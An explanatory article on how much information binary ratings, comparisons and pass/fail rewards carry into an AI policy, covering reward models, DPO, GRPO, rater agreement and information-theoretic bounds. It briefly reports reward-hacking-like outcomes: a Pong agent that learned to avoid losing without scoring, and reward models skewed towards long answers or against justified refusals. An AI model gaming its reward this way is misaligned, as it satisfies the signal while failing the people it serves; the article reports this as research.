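# How Much Information Binary Ratings Carry into an AI Policy

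## Ratings, policies and the bit as a unit

Many AI systems, including most chatbots, are trained partly on judgements with only two possible values, called ratings. A person picks the better of two answers, a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, or a program checks a solution and returns pass or fail. The system being trained is a policy, which is a rule, now usually a language model, that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. The rater uses ratings to convey the behaviour they want from the policy, called the target. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. We can therefore ask how many bits the ratings carry and how far those bits can change what the policy does.

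An early experiment suggested that a policy could be trained with a small number of bits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot named Hopper to do backflips. The robot began by moving randomly. From time to time, an evaluator watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's accompanying announcement, described this as "900 bits of feedback".

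Strictly, 900 is the number of questions, not the number of bits. The evaluator could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Training discarded the "can't tell" answers and kept the ties, so each recorded answer had three possible values and could hold up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An answer that anyone could have predicted holds far less than one bit. Backflips can also take fewer questions. *Preference Transformer* (2023) got Hopper to do double backflips, a harder task, from 300 queries. Its model of the evaluator's preferences used the history of the movement, including the number of rotations, and a model without that history failed.

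For comparison, OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips. It worked, though they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one learned from ratings. The code is about 190 characters long, or some 1,500 bits at eight bits per character. This encoding is wasteful, but it allows a comparison with the ratings in bits. Neither bit count includes the skill of moving the joints, which the policy learned from about 70 hours of simulated practice. The ratings only specified the goal of that practice.

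### How ratings reach a policy

Christiano and colleagues put a second network, called a reward model, between the evaluator and the robot. It learns from the ratings to score new outputs in the rater's place. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback. Every output has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point higher than B, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

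Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, which is the policy before training on ratings. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting ratings as the policy changed. When they collected all the ratings at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys.

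Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each output y by e^(r(y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Read backwards, the relation assigns a reward to every policy:

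r(y) = β ln [π(y) / π_base(y)] + a constant

Here π(y) is the policy's probability for y, and the constant is the same for all answers to one prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

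Where a program can check the answer, developers often use policy gradients on the pass/fail result. The policy produces an output, and training shifts its parameters in the direction that makes that output more likely, multiplied by a number that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, glosses as "how good was it?" DeepSeek used a common form of the method, GRPO, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and GRPO scored each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 pass or all fail, no answer differs from the mean, and the rewards do not change the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way with a second reward of equal weight for correct formatting, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

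One system can combine several of these methods. The full DeepSeek-R1 added two reward models for general questions, one trained on 66,000 comparisons and the other on 106,000 responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons came from another language model, so a rater need not be a person. Collecting more detailed ratings does not always give training more information. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, some early projects let people grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a binary choice before training the reward model.

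### Measuring what a rating conveys

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, the number of bits needed to identify it. Entropy is the average surprisal. If a rater prefers A to B half of the time, each rating has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a binary outcome. If the rater prefers A nine times in ten, a rating for A has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and a rating for B has 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.47 bits.

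Entropy counts all uncertainty, including the part that has nothing to do with the target. Mutual information leaves that part out:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

H(Y) is the entropy of the rating, and H(Y | T) is the entropy that remains once the target T is known. Suppose the target is equally likely to be "prefer A" or "prefer B", and the rater presses the wrong button one time in ten. The rating has an entropy of 1 bit. Because of the slips, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain even when the target is known, so the rating carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the target.

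Channel capacity is the most mutual information that one use of a noisy channel can convey under any mix of messages. For this rater it is 0.53 bits, reached when the two targets are equally common. If nine targets in ten were "prefer A", the rater would convey only 0.21 bits at the same error rate, because a learner could have guessed most of the answers beforehand.

KL divergence compares two policies and needs no rater at all. The divergence of a new policy q from a base policy p is

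D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

summed over all outputs y. Take a base policy that gives output A with probability 1/8 and output B otherwise. A new policy that gives each half of the time lies 0.60 bits away, and one that always gives A lies 3 bits away. Direction matters. Measured from the even policy back to the base, the first distance is 0.46 bits. The second becomes infinite, since a policy that never gives B cannot account for a B at any price.

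Under the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its source. If the target influences the ratings, and only the ratings influence the policy, then the policy contains no more information about the target than the ratings did, and usually less. For example, if the rater above passes on 0.53 bits and a program then misreads one rating in ten, the combined error rate is 18% and only 0.32 bits remain.

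*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the inequality to reward functions. It shows that a designer who sends a k-bit message can give an AI system at most k bits of information about what the designer really wants. A set of comparisons is such a message, so by this argument 900 strictly binary answers convey at most 900 bits about the target, however good the algorithm that processes them.

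The bound assumes that information reaches the policy only through the ratings, and Christiano and colleagues tried to remove other sources. In the standard version of several of their tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they removed those endings. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its base policy has already learned a great deal about human preferences from ordinary text, so in that case the bound limits only the information that the ratings add.

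### Four quantities called bits

Writers on this subject use "bits" for at least four things:

- **Label entropy** is the entropy of the ratings themselves. OpenAI's 900 is roughly a count of this kind.
- **Target information** is the mutual information between the ratings and the target. It can never exceed the label entropy. Marklund and colleagues reason about information of this kind.
- **Stored information** is the mutual information between the ratings and the trained weights. It differs from the room available in the weights, which people also state in bits: Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the size of GPT-4 at about 3 × 10¹³ bits.
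- **Policy shift** is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy.

Comparisons across these categories are common and can be useful. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced in training and compares the total with the number of parameters in a small adapter, an add-on trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. The total is an upper bound on label entropy, while the parameter count measures storage capacity. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 5.3 million bits concerned the target or how much the policy changed.

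A policy with two outputs is enough to show how the four differ. The base policy gives A with probability 1/8 and B with probability 7/8, and the target is equally likely to be "always A" or "always B". A rater compares A with B three times, with an independent 1/10 chance of error each time. Training then makes the policy always give the output that won the most comparisons.

The label entropy is 2.27 bits, less than 3 because the three answers tend to agree. The target information is 0.86 bits. The stored information is exactly 1 bit, since the weights record which output won but not how the vote split. About 0.82 bits of this concern the target, and the rest records the rater's mistakes. The policy shift is 3 bits if A wins but only 0.19 bits if B wins, because the base policy already gave B nearly always.

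If A is rarer in the base policy, with a probability of 1/1024, a win for A moves the policy by 10 bits from three binary answers. The label entropy, the target information and the stored information stay the same. A gentler training rule would reduce the shift, also without changing these three quantities.

With more outputs, the ratings may not determine how far a perfectly rated policy has moved from the base policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five outputs, three of which pass. The base policy gives the passing outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so it passes half the time. A policy that drops the failures and keeps the passing outputs in their old proportions is 1 bit from the base, and Dymetman proves that no policy that always passes is closer. A policy that always gives the first output is 3.32 bits away, yet both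 policies receive the same pass/fail reward because both always pass.

Mixing up the quantities leads to wrong predictions about training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so every token supplies some signal. A pass/fail reward supplies one bit for an output that may be thousands of tokens long. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that SFT on the policy's own successful outputs does worse in practice than policy gradients, although counting information per token predicts that it should do far better.

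The data-processing inequality explains part of this. The policy wrote those tokens before any rating arrived, so only the selection of outputs that passed depends on the target. Thousands of tokens of training text therefore contain no more information about the target than the pass/fail results used to select them. This removes the advantage expected from the per-token count, but it does not explain why policy gradients perform better.

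What ratings can do depends on which of the four quantities is the limit. If it is target information, an overseer who wants finer control needs more ratings or more informative ones, and so does a hostile rater. If it is storage, more trainable weights would help. If the policy can shift a long way on very little information, as in the two-output example, a few ratings may be enough to change its behaviour greatly, whether or not they are enough to specify the new behaviour precisely.

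## How many bits one rating carries

An overseer collects ratings for the target information in them, and a rating cannot hold more of that than its entropy. If a rater prefers output A with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a rater prefers A with probability p = 0.99, a rating carries only 0.08 bits on average. A rating for B carries 6.6 bits, but only about one in a hundred ratings favors B, and the other ninety-nine confirm what a learner would have guessed. A thousand such ratings carry at most 81 bits.

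Raters also make mistakes. A binary symmetric channel models this by assuming that every question has a right answer and that the rater gives the wrong one with a fixed probability e, whichever answer is right. For a rater who presses the wrong button one time in ten, e is 0.1. The channel's capacity is 1 − H(e) bits per rating, which falls to zero if the rater answers by tossing a coin.

### From agreement to bits

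Most ratings have no answer key, so nobody can measure e directly. Researchers instead report how often two raters agree. An older figure is 73%, which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

If we treat this agreement rate as the rater's accuracy, then e = 0.27 and a label carries 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. This is correct if the second rater is infallible. It is also correct if both raters know the right answer on the same 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, because they would then match each other as often as they match the truth.

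Alternatively, both raters may err independently and at the same rate on every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

At 73% agreement, each rater's error rate e is about 0.16 and a label carries 0.36 bits. This figure is higher than under the first reading because each rater is now responsible for only some of the disagreements. At 63% agreement, the two readings give 0.05 and 0.20 bits, so a ten-point drop in agreement loses about half of the information or more.

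Recent datasets show similar rates of agreement. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with at least three experts on each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples.

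| Agreement | Bits if agreement is accuracy | Bits if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (*TaP*) | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 73% (InstructGPT, 2022) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 71.4% (Lv and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 63% (for comparison) | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels, and note that their own model comes close at 65.7%. That follows if every pair is either obvious or a toss-up. If the experts instead err independently, a model that always gave the right answer would match their majority vote about 92% of the time, and 65.7% would be far below that limit.

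Low agreement does not always mean that raters were careless. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the pairs hard to rank. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, professionals spent over an hour on each comparison of work from their own field, and their agreement was still only 70.8%. That measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so it does not convert directly into bits. The graders agreed most about the weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

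High agreement can also mislead. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an older dataset of scored answers, raised a measure of agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, partly by collecting up to five ratings per sample and keeping the three closest to each other. With binary labels, this procedure would produce perfect agreement even among raters who toss coins, because any five tosses include three alike. In *TaP*, language models used as raters agree with each other more than 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, 90% agreement would mean 0.70 bits per label, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without adding information.

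A developer can also buy several ratings of the same pair. At the error rate implied by 71.4% agreement, three labels on one pair carry 0.67 bits, only twice as much as one label. A majority vote keeps 0.60 of those bits, because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous or split. Three labels on different pairs would carry 1.01 bits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives some evidence that spreading labels across pairs does no harm. On pairs where three raters had agreed, reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair were right 72.5% of the time, and models trained only on unanimous pairs were right 72.9% of the time.

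### Which comparisons tell a learner most

Using a single error rate for all pairs is a simplification. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the lower-scoring output with probability σ(−|Δ|), where Δ = r_A − r_B is the difference between the two scores. This error rate is 50% when the scores are equal and falls towards zero as the gap widens.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions that lead to this formula. Every output has one true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each score and always picks the output with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the share of raters who choose A is σ(Δ). Each rater's choice is fixed, so all of the randomness comes from which rater is drawn.

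Under this model, if a learner knows the size of the gap but thinks either output is equally likely to be better, the comparison is a binary symmetric channel with error rate σ(−|Δ|). It carries 1 − H(σ(|Δ|)) bits about the order, so pairs with larger gaps are more informative to compare.

The opposite holds for estimating the size of the gap, Δ. Let p = σ(Δ), the probability of a label for A. As Δ rises, the log-probability of a label for A changes at the rate 1 − p, and that of a label for B at the rate −p. The average square of these rates, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), is the Fisher information from one comparison. With n comparisons, Δ can be estimated with a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), which is smallest at Δ = 0.

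| Gap Δ | Chance that the better output wins | Bits about the order | Standard error of Δ after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.75 |

One comparison provides, on average, 0.045 bits of information for distinguishing a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.5, but only 0.003 bits for distinguishing a gap of 4 from a gap of 4.5. When nearly everyone prefers A, more votes for A add little information about how much better it is.

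The figures for order assume that the learner starts with no idea which output is better. Wide gaps are often obvious beforehand. If the learner is already 95% sure of the direction, a comparison across a gap of 4 carries 0.22 bits instead of 0.87. The best question about order is therefore one where raters will agree but the learner cannot predict what they will say. (Near-ties need many more samples, a cost that the section on dueling bandits works out.)

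Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several finished answers. But the result of training with a penalty for leaving the base policy also depends on how far apart the rewards are, so two reward models that rank outputs identically can produce quite different policies.

### Thumbs, ties, grades and rankings

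A pairwise choice and a thumbs label can each carry up to 1 bit, but the thumbs label also depends on the rater's private standard for a good answer. A comparison largely cancels out that standard. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected pairwise choices and five-point ratings of single items from experts on aesthetics. Some experts gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others 81%. The experts' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items singly, and at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs.

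Another problem with voluntary labels is that most people don't leave them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot could leave on a message. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the rest were labeled zero. At that rate, the label has an entropy of 0.011 bits, but it may carry much less information about quality. If half of all answers were good, and users put a heart on one good answer in 500 and on no bad ones, each label would carry only 0.001 bits about whether the answer was good. The researchers raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%, which increases the entropy to 0.47 bits per example without collecting any new reactions.

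Users also rate some kinds of reply more often than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often at a friendly goodbye, and that their reward model gave lower scores to justified refusals. *CharacterFlywheel* describes users who skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Collecting many ratings makes up for how rarely users give them, but doesn't remove this bias. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted heart rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one, so the labels clearly carried information, but it was about which replies get a heart.

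Allowing ties raises the limit to 1.58 bits. A tie shows that the gap between two answers is small, but not which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people rated 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both raters picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 to 1). If each side wins half the time, that kappa means 84% agreement, which corresponds to 0.57 bits per label if raters' errors are independent. So many disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to mention. Raters set that threshold very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, their share of ties ranged from none to 25.7%.

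Graded preferences, such as "much better" and "slightly better", can hold still more, up to 2.32 bits on a five-point scale. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) code each grade as a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. They prove that if the average grade for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A, graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Because the theorem concerns only this bound, it does not guarantee a lower error in any particular case.

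The same ordering holds in bits. Tossing a coin that favours A with probability equal to the grade turns the grade into a binary label, and under the assumption this label is statistically identical to an ordinary one. By the data-processing inequality, a binary label therefore carries no more information than a grade. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two outputs and the learner doesn't know which. A binary label then carries 0.28 bits. If raters can also call a tie, they could satisfy the assumption by doing so 40% of the time and naming the more popular output the other 60%, and each label would then carry 0.60 bits.

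Those raters never name the less popular output, and people are unlikely to be that consistent. Liu and colleagues simulated their labels with a large reward model. In their tests, a small Llama model's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. Evidence from real raters is less favorable to grades. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They picked the same side 74% of the time if they had first said "much better" and 59% if they had said "slightly better". If both answers are equally noisy readings of a stable preference, those labels carry 0.38 and 0.13 bits about which output the rater prefers. Under that assumption, using the grades raises the average only from 0.26 to 0.28 bits. The sample is tiny, and the calculation leaves out any information the grades may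 give about how much better one output is.

The Llama 3 team, according to Liu and colleagues, collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and threw away the others.

A ranking of K outputs has K! possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ K! bits. That is 4.58 bits for four outputs and 18.5 for nine. Splitting these rankings into pairs yields 6 labels for four outputs and 36 for nine, so a developer who counts one bit per pair overstates the information, even if the rater made no mistakes. Picking only the best of four outputs gives at most 2 bits. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes this pick-from-many format as the default for image generators.

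### Measuring whole datasets

Shen and colleagues compared four public preference datasets by scale, noise and "information content", training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. More data usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often did not improve scores on a general benchmark. In one comparison on that benchmark, training on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

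Shen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, although the same flips would cut the information in a label with a 16% error rate from 0.36 bits to 0.05. Two things explain much of this difference. First, guessing already scores 50%, so a model that falls to 79% of a best accuracy of 70% is at 55%, close to chance. Second, accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and the noise pulled the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 without usually reversing them. The models that did well had more labels than they needed to get the order right, and the lost information showed up as lower confidence.

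The paper uses "information content" to mean the dissimilarity between the two answers, computed from numerical representations of the texts, rather than a quantity in bits. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model and made little difference to the larger ones. This may be because preferences in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the difference in quality between the answers, which dissimilarity doesn't measure. Two answers can use very different words and be equally good, or differ only in one decisive fact.

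### Disagreement that is not error

All of these capacity figures are based on the assumption that disagreement is a failure to report one right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what raters disagreed about in two datasets. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. In samples of these pairs, answer length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, while errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Unclear prompts and differences over formatting were also common.

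Consider a population in which 84% of people firmly prefer short answers and 16% firmly prefer long ones. Two people drawn at random agree 73% of the time, just like two raters who each err 16% of the time. If the target is the majority's preference but the learner does not know which side that is, a label still carries 0.36 bits. The noise model writes off the other 0.64 bits as error, although here they are accurate information about the person who gave the rating. A learner can use them if it knows who rated what. (What a policy should do with such a mixture is a separate question, which the section on specifying behaviour takes up.)

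Standard reward models mostly lose this information. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. In one dataset, even on pairs that most raters called a tie, the model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.66. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying divided pairs, so the labels contained usable information about the disagreement.

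Asking the same person twice helps separate preference from noise, because people should repeat choices that reflect firm preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 68% of their choices, though answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a change. These raters were judging answers to questions from their own chat histories, yet they were less consistent with themselves than most groups of raters are with each other. So not all disagreement between raters reflects a difference in values.

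*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some ratings reflect no preference at all. People asked to judge something they have no view on will usually still answer, and their answers can depend on the wording or the order of the options. Repeating the question to check whether a rater is consistent doesn't catch every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may take it to mean "emotionally supportive", so both can be consistent while answering different questions.

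Their results are also evidence against the symmetric channel itself. In two datasets, inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Errors that lean the same way don't cancel out as ratings accumulate, as independent errors would, so a larger dataset only makes a learner more confident in the wrong answer.

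## How many ratings it takes to specify a behaviour

If each rating carries so little, a target that takes many bits to describe must take many ratings. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A binary rating conveys at most one bit.
2. With the base policy, training algorithm, prompts and random seed fixed, n ratings can lead to at most 2ⁿ different final policies.
3. Singling out one target from M equally likely and distinguishable ones takes log₂ M bits.
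4. Therefore n must be at least about log₂ M.

A decision tree proves the second premise. Everything is fixed before the first rating, so the algorithm has only one possible first question, such as whether output A is better than output B. Each of the two possible answers starts a branch. Everything is again fixed on each branch, so each branch has exactly one next question, which may differ from the other's. Each further rating at most doubles the number of branches, so after n ratings there are at most 2ⁿ endpoints, each with one final policy. This holds even if the algorithm chooses every question based on all the earlier answers.

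If M is larger than 2ⁿ, training with a given random seed can't reach every target. When the M targets are equally likely and each needs a different policy, training reaches the right one with probability at most 2ⁿ/M. An overseer who gives ten fewer ratings than log₂ M therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of success. Choosing a new random seed doesn't help, because the limit holds for every seed and so for the average over seeds.

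### Objections to the premises

A label conveys at most one bit, but a rater may also convey information by choosing what to rate. If a user picks one of 1,024 conversations, that choice can carry 10 bits. The argument still works if we count such choices as part of the message, but then the number of ratings understates the number of bits. The section on what overseers can specify covers examples chosen by a teacher.

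Developers also rarely keep everything except the ratings fixed, which the 2ⁿ bound requires. A developer who trains 16 policies with different seeds and keeps the best adds up to 4 bits, and rewriting an instruction in the prompt can add hundreds. This information reaches the policy from the overseer without passing through the ratings.

The claim about log₂ M assumes that the targets are equally likely and distinguishable. If the base policy already favours some targets, those need fewer bits, as the section on the base model explains. Targets can be indistinguishable because the overseer doesn't care about the difference between them, which makes the task easier, or because they produce exactly the same ratings, in which case no number of ratings can separate them.

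Even when all the premises hold, log₂ M is only a minimum. It doesn't guarantee that any method can succeed with that many ratings.

### Ordering 20 outputs

There are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 outputs, so specifying one order takes log₂ 20! ≈ 61.1 bits. No method can guarantee finding the order with fewer than 62 comparisons, and some sorting methods never need more than 62 if every answer is correct. With 50 correct answers, the chance of finding the exact order is at most 2⁵⁰/20!, or about 1 in 2,000.

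Real ratings contain errors. A rating that is 73% accurate carries 0.16 bits, so rating each of the 190 pairs once yields at most about 30 bits. This is half of what the order requires, even though 190 ratings are three times as many as a sorting method needs when every rating is correct.

The conclusion depends on why raters disagree. If 73% is instead the rate at which raters with independent errors agree, each label carries 0.36 bits, and 190 labels could carry up to 69 bits. The bit count then no longer rules out recovering the order.

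### Fano's inequality

In the early 1950s, Robert Fano derived an inequality that gives a minimum error rate for a learner with too few bits to identify its target. Let V be the target, drawn with equal probability from M possibilities, and let P be the probability that the learner's guess is wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the proof by resolving in two steps the uncertainty about V that remains once we know the guess. Finding out whether the guess is right provides at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, finding V among the other M − 1 targets takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore less than 1 + P log₂ M bits.

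The guess must have removed the rest of the original log₂ M bits. If I is the mutual information between the guess and the target, then

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information *I* cannot exceed the information in the ratings, which is at most *nC* for *n* ratings of capacity *C*. Scarlett and Cevher show that this limit holds even when each question depends on earlier answers, as long as the errors are independent.

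For the 20 outputs, 30 bits of information give P ≥ 0.49, so at least 49% of attempts to recover the exact order must fail. The true failure rate is much higher. There are 2¹⁹⁰ possible records of the 190 labels, and on average each order can be the guess for only 1/20! of them. Even if each order is the guess for the records closest to its own error-free record, the guess is right less than 1% of the time.

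Fano's inequality is often loose, but it requires only an upper bound on mutual information, so it works for almost any kind of noise. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses it to prove lower bounds for ranking, where counting records exactly would be harder.

### How tolerance for error lowers the requirement

Few overseers need a policy to match their target exactly. Suppose the target is an answer length between 0 and 1,000 words, and the policy may miss it by up to 50 words. Every possible target is within 50 words of one of ten lengths, spaced 100 words apart from 50 to 950. Finding the right one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or four yes-or-no questions. A tolerance of 5 words requires a hundred lengths and seven questions.

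In general, we choose a distance between targets, such as the share of comparisons on which they disagree, and a tolerance ε. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of targets needed for every possible target to lie within ε of at least one of them. A packing is a set of targets more than 2ε apart from each other, and the packing number is the size of the largest such set. A policy can be within ε of at most one member of a packing, so if the target is a member and the policy is within ε of it, we can tell which member it is. The packing number can therefore serve as M in Fano's inequality. It never exceeds N(ε), because no two members of a packing can lie within ε of the same point.

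Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the inequality that allows for tolerance directly. It replaces M with M divided by the largest number of targets that one guess can be close enough to. In the 20-output example, about 21 billion orders differ from any given order on at most 19 of the 190 pairs. If the overseer accepts that many mistakes, the requirement falls from 61 to 27 bits. Other relaxed goals need even less:

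| What the overseer needs to find | Bits needed | Minimum ratings at 1 bit each | Minimum ratings at 0.16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact order | 61.1 | 62 | about 380 |
| An order with at most 19 pairs wrong | 26.8 | 27 | about 170 |
| The best five outputs, in any order | 13.9 | 14 | about 90 |
| The best output | 4.3 | 5 | about 27 |

The table gives only minimums, and some can't be achieved. Finding the best of 20 outputs by comparing pairs takes at least 19 correct answers rather than 5, because each of the other outputs has to lose at least once. 190 noisy labels could carry the 27 bits needed to order 90% of the pairs correctly, but a simple method might not extract all that information. If raters are wrong 27% of the time, ranking the outputs by their number of wins orders only about 82% of pairs correctly.

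### Arbitrary questions and weighted features

Binary feedback is most informative when the learner can ask any yes-or-no question, including "is the target in this half of the list?" *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, report 1990, journal article 1993) proves that log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, are both necessary and sufficient for a deterministic learner that must always get within ε of the target.

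A learner can find a target to within ε in ⌈log₂ N(ε)⌉ yes-or-no questions by listing N(ε) targets that cover all the possibilities and halving the list with each question. With fewer questions, the decision tree would have fewer than N(ε) endpoints, so some target would lie more than ε from all of them. Allowing the learner to fail half the time lowers this bound by only one question, although the proof then uses a tolerance of 2ε. If answers are wrong at random, the learner is in effect receiving a message through a binary symmetric channel, and the number of questions grows by a factor of about 1/C, where C is the channel's capacity.

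These results let us count the ratings needed under a common model of preferences. Suppose that each output has d features, such as its length and how many sources it names, and that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The target is a list of d weights. Doubling all the weights leaves every preference unchanged, so only their proportions matter. Let ε be the share of output pairs that the learned weights put in the wrong order.

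The number of questions depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of pairs that the possible targets can order in every combination. For d weighted features it is d. For small ε, the bound that Kulkarni and colleagues give then becomes

log₂ N(ε) ≤ d log₂[(5.44/ε) ln(5.44/ε)] + 1

With 10 features and a tolerance of 1%, 119 arbitrary questions are enough. If the differences between paired outputs point equally often in all directions, at least 46 are necessary, by a geometric packing argument. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the range, to between 96 and 236. Reducing the tolerance tenfold, to 0.1%, increases the range less, to between 76 and 157 with 10 features. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features but only logarithmically with the accuracy.

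Those questions can be about the weights themselves, but a rating only compares two outputs, so only the lower bound applies to ratings. At 0.16 bits per rating, 46 bits already requires nearly 300 ratings.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions can be worse than random examples. A policy's error rate depends on which prompts people actually send. If the learner knows nothing about that, no fixed number of questions is enough to learn an infinite class of targets. Random prompts provide this information by showing which cases matter. Developers get it from usage data, which the count of ratings doesn't include.

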